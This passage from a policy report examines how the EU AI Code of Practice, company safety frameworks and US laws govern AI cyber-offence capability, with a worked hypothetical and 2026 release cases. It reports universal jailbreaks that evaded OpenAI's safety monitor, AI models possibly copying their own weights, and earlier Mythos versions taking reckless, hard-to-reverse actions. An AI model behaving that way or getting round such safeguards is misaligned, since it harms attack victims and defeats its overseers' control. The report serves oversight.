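A score of 23 out of 40 does not measure how much damage Heron could do, so Measure 3.3 requires Alder to model the risk by working out how an attack using Heron could lead to actual harm. Under Measure 3.4, Alder must then estimate the probability and severity of that harm.

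In the scenario where a gang attacks hospitals, Alder might estimate a 50% chance that some gang gets around Heron's refusals within a year and, if one does, a 20% chance that this leads to a successful campaign the gang could not have managed otherwise. The chance of such a campaign is then 10% a year (0.5 × 0.2). If it would cause €50 million to €200 million in damage, the expected damage is €5 million to €20 million a year.

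Now suppose Alder improves its safeguards, and the chance of getting around them falls from 50% to 10%. The probability of a successful campaign falls to 2%, and the expected damage falls to between €1 million and €4 million. The estimated risk is a fifth of what it was, although Heron's capability is the same: it still solves 23 tasks when testers remove its safeguards.

These precise-looking numbers are guesses about criminals Alder doesn't know. The Code doesn't require figures, so a company can instead call the risk "moderate" or place it in a table of likelihood and impact. This avoids false precision but makes the estimates harder for the AI Office to compare or check.

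### Tiers and acceptance

For each specified risk, Measure 4.1 requires Alder to define systemic risk tiers, the Code's equivalent of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and defined by model capabilities, though Alder may also include propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any Heron has reached.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a cyber tier could look like. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it for a hypothetical developer. A model reaches the tier if, after elicitation, it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking tasks that take a typical expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests. METR stresses that the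 Code does not prescribe this tier and that the safeguards may not be sufficient for it.

If Alder adopts the same tier, Heron has reached it, because it solved 57.5% of the tasks. With the first result of 14 tasks, or 35%, it would have stayed below the tier. If Heron has reached the tier, Alder also needs a higher one, perhaps for tasks that take an expert 40 hours. Reaching the top of its scale would not automatically stop Alder from releasing a model, but Alder would have to extend the scale and justify the addition.

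The Code also requires a safety margin. Suppose Heron had solved 18 of the 40 tasks, or 45%. If these tasks were a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 60%. Alder could not rule out that Heron had passed the 50% mark, so it might apply the tier's safeguards from a score of 35%. The margin must also allow for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and the possibility that safeguards fail. The Code sets no minimum margin.

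When Alder decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must consider everything from its risk analysis, including the scenarios and estimates, and not just Heron's capabilities. Its safety margin must also reflect how well the safeguards work. Heron can therefore be above a tier and still pose an acceptable risk. In that case Alder needs stronger safeguards, and it must use the wider assessment to determine whether they are enough.

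The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* favoured "if-then" requirements, under which a company that finds a certain capability must put certain safeguards in place. But it noted that capabilities are "not risks in themselves", and it let companies define tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or a combination of these. The final version requires the definitions to include capabilities. One advantage is that a company can test a capability before release, while expected harm depends on guesses like Alder's.

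The disadvantage is that a low capability score may falsely reassure a company, since attackers also misuse weaker models, as in the cases Anthropic described in September 2026. A company that focuses on whether its newest model has reached a tier could give too little attention to such misuse, even though the Code requires it to monitor its models after release.

### Going ahead with safeguards

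Alder decides that Heron's cyber risk is unacceptable without further protection. Under Measure 4.2, it can proceed with the model's development, release or use only after determining that the risk is acceptable. Until then, it must take appropriate steps, such as restricting or postponing the release and adding safeguards, and afterwards repeat risk identification, analysis and acceptance.

Commitment 8 requires Alder to assign clear responsibility for these risks. Alder can meet it by having an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. But that executive still works for Alder, and the company's managers make the final decision.

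Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that can withstand attempts to defeat them and that suit the way Alder distributes the model. Examples include filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and staging access. Alder could first offer Heron's full hacking abilities to 40 vetted security teams, study how they use them, and then admit more customers. The general public would get a version that refuses to write exploits.

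Appendix 3.3 requires Alder to test these safeguards too. If a filter blocks 98% of requests for exploits, about 20 out of 1,000 still get through, and an attacker may need only one working exploit. A stricter filter would also block more defenders. The Code encourages methods that reduce a risk without removing useful abilities, but acknowledges that they take more technical effort.

Under Commitment 6, Alder must also protect Heron's weights and name the attackers it wants to keep out. At a minimum, these include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. The Code counts AI models among the insiders because a model could try to copy its own weights. Appendix 4 lists measures such as encryption, strict control over access to the weights, and isolated environments for running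 models.

Ten people is also Jacob Klein's estimate of the team GTG-1002 would have needed without AI. If models can replace much of such a team, a smaller group could become as dangerous as the attackers in the Code's definition. Alder must take Heron's abilities into account when it sets its security goal. A model that can hack well is attractive to foreign intelligence services, so a plan that ignored those services would be hard to justify.

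Models less capable than at least one freely downloadable model are exempt from Commitment 6, since a thief would gain little by stealing them. Alder cannot use this exemption for Heron unless someone publishes the weights of a more capable model.

### What the AI Office gets to read

Before release, Alder writes a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why Heron's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. One such condition might be that attackers can reliably get around the filter. Alder must also explain how it reached its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

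Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all test results relevant to understanding the risk. Alder must describe how it elicited Heron's abilities, how it scored the tests and how Heron compares with people where such a comparison exists. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. The AI Office should therefore see both the 23 solved tasks and why Alder thinks ordinary users cannot use that ability.

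The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let officials see what the model did, but five samples can easily miss a problem. Suppose a software error spoiled 2% of Heron's test runs. Five random runs would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one spoiled run (1 − 0.98⁵). With 100 runs, the chance rises to 87%. Alder must also include any particular run that is important for understanding the risk. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but officials may not know to ask if they notice nothing odd in the first five.

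Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside evaluators, who still decide whether to publish their findings. If nobody outside the company tested Heron, Alder must show that one of the exceptions applied.

The AI Office receives the report by the day of the release. If it believes Alder is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Either way, the Code does not give officials time to study the evidence before customers can use Heron, so any objection may come after the release. The public may see even less, because signatories publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

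### After the release

Heron's tests took place under artificial conditions, so Alder must keep monitoring what happens in real use. Measure 3.5 suggests methods such as following online forums and known malware, rewarding people who report flaws, and analysing usage in ways that protect privacy. Alder must also give independent evaluators free access to Heron's most capable public version, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The access requirement does not apply to similarly safe or safer models.

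Alder may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators if they follow certain rules, such as not putting public safety at serious risk. It can delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days, or longer if publication would materially increase the systemic risk. These protections are useful to a security researcher who finds a way around Heron's filter.

Signatories and the AI Office are still working out how to use what they learn from monitoring. In July 2026, the AI Office and a taskforce of signatories discussed how information about real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

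If monitoring results undermine the reasons for accepting Heron's risk, Alder must update the Model Report. Alder must also update the report every six months while Heron is among its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed. If Alder deliberately changes Heron in a way that requires an update, such as by giving it access to new tools, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version to customers.

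Suppose a gang uses Heron to shut down a hospital's network for a week. Commitment 9 sets deadlines for the first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. These deadlines run from when Alder becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that Heron contributed to the harm is enough to trigger them.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
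|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The five-day deadline may not fully solve a problem with the AI Act, whose definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks. Under the deadline, Alder would not have to decide whether the hospital's disruption was irreversible before reporting it. But the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A company could therefore argue that the theft of a firm's technical plans, or any other attack that causes none of the harms listed in the Act, is not a serious incident. Samwald and colleagues weaken this argument by stating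 that signatories should interpret the measures in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could remove the doubt by publishing guidance.

After its first report, Alder must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must explain the root cause, including any failure of safeguards. A near miss, such as an attack the hospital stopped in time, does not need its own report, but it can still require Alder to review its framework or update the Model Report.

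### Companies set their own limits

The Code never specifies how much hacking ability is too much. Suppose a rival, Birch, has a model with the same results as Heron but sets its first cyber tier at tasks that take an expert 40 hours. Birch's model has not reached that tier, so Birch may see no need to check its customers' identities. Alder and Birch could both be following the Code if each can justify its tiers.

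The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have made such differences harder to defend. It required companies to define risk tiers on a fixed scale, comparable across signatories where possible, with at least one unacceptable tier for each risk. The final text contains no common scale. The second draft also included performance indicators, but the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed them while tightening the reporting commitments. The loss of the indicators matters less than the loss of the common scale. One indicator measured the percentage of risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier, and a company could have scored 100% with tiers that were far too high.

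The drafters left companies room partly because, as they acknowledge in the final text, people are still learning how best to make these models safe. They also write that they want to recognise companies that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A fixed number of solved tasks could also become outdated within months. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, similarly described the third draft as an attempt to meet safety objectives while leaving companies flexible about how they do so.

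*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of that draft overly complex, inflexible and beyond what the Act requires. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, welcomed the draft's greater openness about how providers decide on releases but objected that it reduced transparency requirements overall. Transparency matters for cyber because outsiders can hardly judge a company's limits if they only see a summary. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argued that the Code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices.

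The incentive probably depends on how well the AI Office examines what companies send it. It receives unredacted frameworks from all signatories that have systemic-risk models, so it could notice that Birch's tier is much higher than Alder's and ask why, but it needs enough qualified staff to do this. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters called for regular updates to the chapter, continuous guidance from the AI Office and a safety unit of 100 people. A year later, the Commission's AI safety staff was still far short of 100.

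## What do developers' own safety frameworks promise about cyber capability?

The EU Code of Practice lets each company decide what level of hacking ability is unacceptable, and companies state their limits in safety frameworks. In its framework, OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous cyber capability and promises to halt development at the higher one. Anthropic made a similar promise about catastrophic risks in general but withdrew it in February 2026. Several US laws and the Code now give these frameworks some legal weight, but each company still decides whether its own model has reached a threshold.

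### The Seoul commitments

Developers began writing frameworks before any law required them. METR had proposed that companies name dangerous capabilities in advance and tie safeguards to them. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

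No government could enforce this pledge. OpenAI (2025) reported on its own progress shortly before the Paris summit and cited its framework as part of its work on frontier risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies features the companies' documents share, including conditions for halting development and plans to test models' full capabilities. METR also notes that each policy approaches risk differently, and the differences are large for cyber.

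### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations.

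There are also two ways to reach the Critical threshold. A model reaches it if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

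Words such as "many" and "reasonably" give OpenAI a lot of discretion in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. The company decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached one, but the framework doesn't list those scores, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. The eight-hour tier in METR's example framework is easier to check than OpenAI's wording.

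A model with High capability needs several kinds of protection:

- OpenAI must secure the model against theft, starting during development.
- Before releasing it outside the company, OpenAI must protect it against misuse. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, or restrict access to trusted customers.
- Before using it widely inside the company, OpenAI must guard against misalignment, meaning that the model acts against its developers' intentions.

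OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This applies even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. Another clause requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues, so specifying them on paper would not be enough.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. Outside experts test the model only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

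OpenAI's framework concentrates on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The NotPetya malware attack of 2017 would not have met that definition, since the US government estimated that it cost about $10 billion. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with smaller harms, but the framework's thresholds do not cover the full range of attacks that a European regulator might care about.

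In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out the required protection against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that this protection is required only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The framework mentions that combination when it describes the risk, but its list of required safeguards has no such condition. The wording favors the critics, though OpenAI's reading would explain why the framework mentions autonomy. No outside body was responsible for settling the dispute.

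### What changed after August 2026

When OpenAI wrote the current framework in 2025, it expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a model called Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

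On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, using the same two conditions as in 2025. As of late November, OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework. It has so far changed its practices instead, and has described them in a series of posts.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains the main promises about cyber capability. OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on the training and internal use it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, and all evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false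 alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

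By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company also said the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access.

These changes make OpenAI's approach less dependent on capability thresholds. OpenAI now wants evidence of how a model behaves during training and whether its environment can contain it, which a score on a hacking test does not provide. But a practice described in a blog post is easier to drop than a rule in a framework with an amendment procedure, and OpenAI says only that its advisory group "may" review the new decisions.

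It is somewhat unclear who does this work at OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the company's 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Its formal thresholds concerned weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. It set none for cyber operations, which were on a list of capabilities that Anthropic would investigate.

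Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

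According to Blockchain News, Anthropic argued that a single company may be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. It cited a report by RAND, a US research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably require government help. This is a good reason not to promise that level of security, but a weaker reason to keep training more capable models without it, since a company can stop training without anyone's help. The case for continuing therefore depends on what competitors would do if the company stopped.

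The new policy relies more on disclosure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a public roadmap of safety goals, which are explicitly not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Some of these reports need external review. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers.

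Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. More frequent reports do not fully answer that objection, because they may help outsiders understand a danger but do not commit Anthropic to stop when it finds one.

There is no clear sign that version 3 added a formal cyber threshold. If it did not, no written rule required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the company did so on its own judgement. Such a decision can be stricter than any framework requires, but outsiders cannot predict whether the company would make it again.

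Anthropic assesses cyber risk in tiers outside the voluntary policy for which it is best known, so that policy is not the best place to look for its cyber limits. In December 2025 it published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for California's new law, and the framework covers cyber offence among other risks. As a signatory of the EU Code, Anthropic must also define cyber tiers for the AI Office.

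### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version had one for cyber, Cyber Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. This comes closer to defining uplift than OpenAI's thresholds do. To apply it, Google DeepMind has to estimate what attackers could already do and how much damage the extra help would cause.

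Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1 in April 2026. In a blog post it later extended, Google DeepMind (2025) said that the update added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, and that it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level. Acting early is sensible for cyber capabilities because attackers also misuse weaker models.

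ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, reports that a model with a critical capability needs a safety case before general release, and that a corporate governance body must approve it. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but its governance section thin, and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

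Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) instead based its limits on outcomes, such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help. Meta promised to stop development if a model would uniquely enable such an outcome and the company could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise would not apply if attackers could achieve the same outcome with another company's model.

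xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set a limit on answers to dangerous requests. In tests for malicious use, the system had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This measures safeguards, so a model that was excellent at hacking could pass as long as it usually refused.

Microsoft has signed the whole EU Code. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), it rates models from low to critical risk in categories that include offensive cyber operations. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

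The table compares the three developers with the most detailed frameworks. The Google DeepMind trigger is the 2025 definition.

| Framework | Trigger | Required safeguard | Who decides | Outside check | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Security during development, protection against misuse before release and against misalignment before wide internal use | Chief executive or delegate, after advice from an internal group. The board can reverse the decision | If OpenAI thinks it is warranted and testers are available | May reduce safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones |
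| OpenAI, Critical | Exploits zero-days in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt until Critical safeguards exist, then sufficient protection during development | As for High | As for High | As for High |
| Anthropic | No formal cyber threshold apparent in its main policy | No specific cyber safeguard apparent. Regular Risk Reports | Anthropic, which must brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust | External review of some Risk Reports. The Trust can request one | No promise to pause without a significant lead over competitors |
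| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Security measures, and a safety case before general release | A corporate governance body | Limited, according to Frontier Risk | Notes that security measures work fully only if the whole industry adopts them |

### What "voluntary" means now

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers still choose the thresholds in their frameworks. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk.

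The law does not specify how much hacking ability is too much, and it does not require an outside audit. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company of this size.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois SB 315 is another state measure on frameworks and audits.

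In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document separate from its Preparedness Framework. It serves as OpenAI's official framework under the Californian law and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. Its definition of cyber offence follows the Code's almost word for word. Of its three cyber tiers, Tier 2 largely repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical one.

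The legal document sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the other document, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so an attack on the scale of NotPetya would count. But it does not repeat the promise to halt development at Critical. It requires OpenAI to withhold a model from release if the remaining risk is too high, and it mainly covers models that the company has already released externally.

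OpenAI's strictest promise about development is therefore in its Preparedness Framework, which it did not designate as its legal framework. OpenAI (2026) calls that document the foundation of its approach and says that it includes practices beyond what the law requires. Breaking the promise to halt might not violate California's duty to follow a published framework, though a court could still ask whether OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages risk. In the EU, the AI Office can read the full framework behind the public summary and check whether it contains the promise.

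ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in about 80 incidents. If the case relies on SB 53, it could show how far courts will hold a developer to its own safety promises.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord cannot be enforced in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

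The accord has had some effect. OpenAI cited it when it gave four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to some of its internal systems in November. Researchers told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access was much narrower than the "employee-like access" chief executive Sam Altman had promised. For example, assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

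Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. The assignments OpenAI has described concern alignment, monitoring and related safeguards, and none is to check whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold.

### Can a company move its own limit?

Critics of voluntary frameworks fear that a company will relax its rules once they become burdensome. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praised the framework for addressing misaligned models inside the company. But it argued that the document committed OpenAI to little, because the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. It also expressed moderate concern about the cyber threshold.

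OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Its stated reason is that the other model has already increased the danger, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

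This makes sense when criminals can download an equally capable model for free, because refusing the same request in ChatGPT then prevents little harm. But OpenAI assesses the conditions itself, and a careless rival makes the last condition easy to meet. If a company released the weights of a Critical-level model with no monitoring or customer checks, OpenAI could stop vetting its own customers, keep a basic filter, and still be more protective than that company. Attackers would then have a second powerful model, which might be easier to use and come with more computing power.

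The clause does not cover the threshold, but OpenAI can change the threshold by amending the Preparedness Framework. Its advisory group recommends amendments and its leadership decides on them. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish only changes to its official framework, so the law might not require it to publish an amendment to the Preparedness Framework alone.

So far, OpenAI has not changed its cyber threshold to suit a model. It applied the 2025 definition of Critical to Astra, although this caused delays and a lot of bad publicity, and it did not invoke the clause on competitors in its announcements. This counts against the most cynical view of voluntary frameworks, that developers will change them to suit their models.

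The 2025 framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, so OpenAI had to work out the Critical standard when it already had the model. Even an honest threshold does little good if the safeguards it requires are undecided until a model arrives. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release 25 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability. They may well have been sufficient, but the company chose the standard and judged its own compliance under commercial pressure.

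Anthropic's change of policy fits the criticism better, because the company openly withdrew a central promise and cited competitors' behaviour as part of the reason. There is no evidence that a particular model's hacking ability prompted the change, but the old pledge turned out not to be a firm limit on Anthropic's conduct.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass a shared capability threshold. They argued that shared standards would stop cautious companies from losing ground to less careful ones. OpenAI said it had paused training, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

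Shared thresholds would remove much of developers' incentive to loosen their own, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce them. Shared thresholds would also be a poor guide to cyber risk by themselves. OpenAI wants to base them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

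## What have developers done when a model crossed a cyber threshold, and who got access?

OpenAI and Anthropic both had to apply their safety rules in 2026. In February, OpenAI sold a programming model to the public although it might have reached the High threshold. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and it later sold closely related models to everyone, with tighter limits. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, but let only a small group of testers use it for the most advanced hacking work. The companies made these decisions themselves, mostly on evidence they had produced. In June, however, the US government overruled Anthropic, and customers worldwide lost access to two of its models for more than two weeks.

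### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a public description of the model's tests and safeguards, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High cyber threshold. It treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule this out.

OpenAI decided what to test by looking at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm. It concluded that attackers had always needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. For each skill, it chose a test and a score that would suggest High capability. Earlier models had missed at least one of these scores, but GPT-5.3-Codex reached all three.

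The model improved most over its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, up from eight. It did no better on hacking puzzles and only slightly better at exploiting flaws in web applications (90% against 87%). The simulated networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones, so OpenAI considered good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. *Model Evaluation*, by the security-testing firm Irregular, describes High as a "conservative deployment posture" and reports that the model completed none of the firm's multi-stage scenarios.

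OpenAI let anyone who logged in use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, but people who often used them for risky work had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Automated monitors looked for suspicious requests and, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, sent the riskiest ones to a weaker model, GPT-5.2. Accounts that repeatedly caused concern could face human review and lose access.

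Before the release, outside testers spent 3,526 hours testing these safeguards. They found six universal jailbreaks, methods that each got all six forbidden test requests past the main monitor. They also found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

OpenAI's internal advisory group still judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI argued that such jailbreaks were hard to find, that it could detect people who used them, and that it would fix the gaps. But its account reviews start with warnings from the same monitor that the jailbreaks evaded, which weakens the claim about detection, although an attacker's failed attempts might still attract attention. OpenAI learned a good deal about its safeguards from the outside tests, but none of the testers could stop the release.

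### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic was more cautious two months later. Before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which it had never done before. Internal use began on 24 February. The model then found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

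Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview cites the model's cyber abilities as the main reason for not making it generally available. Standard tests had become nearly useless for this decision, since the model solved every challenge Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. Anthropic learned more from a new test on an old version of Firefox, in which Mythos Preview could turn four different flaws into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 could do this with only one, and not reliably.

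Anthropic confirms in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so the strictest of these release decisions did not depend on a formal threshold.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that the model would go to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. WaveSpeed, an AI company, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the launch partners, along with more than 40 further organisations. The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests but did not block any automatically, because blocking could have interrupted legitimate defensive work. It also urged partners not to use the model where reckless actions by the model could cause harm that was hard to reverse, since earlier versions had occasionally taken such actions and choosing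 trustworthy customers does not remove that risk.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

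In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. Within ten days it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, to a smaller group. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This testing must have been under way when Anthropic made the announcement. The company may have been waiting for the results, but an outsider who relied on the announcement would have expected a much longer delay.

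Anthropic kept the two-model arrangement for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a page on the personal website mythos.one, reports that Anthropic describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable declines high-risk cyber requests or hands them to an Opus model, while Mythos answers more of them for vetted defenders and researchers. Anthropic wrote in the models' system card that the two have the strongest cyber abilities of any models it has released. The underlying model's capability is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do with it. A regulator would have to assess Fable and Mythos separately, including how easily a Fable user could get the answers meant for Mythos users.

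### GPT-6 Astra

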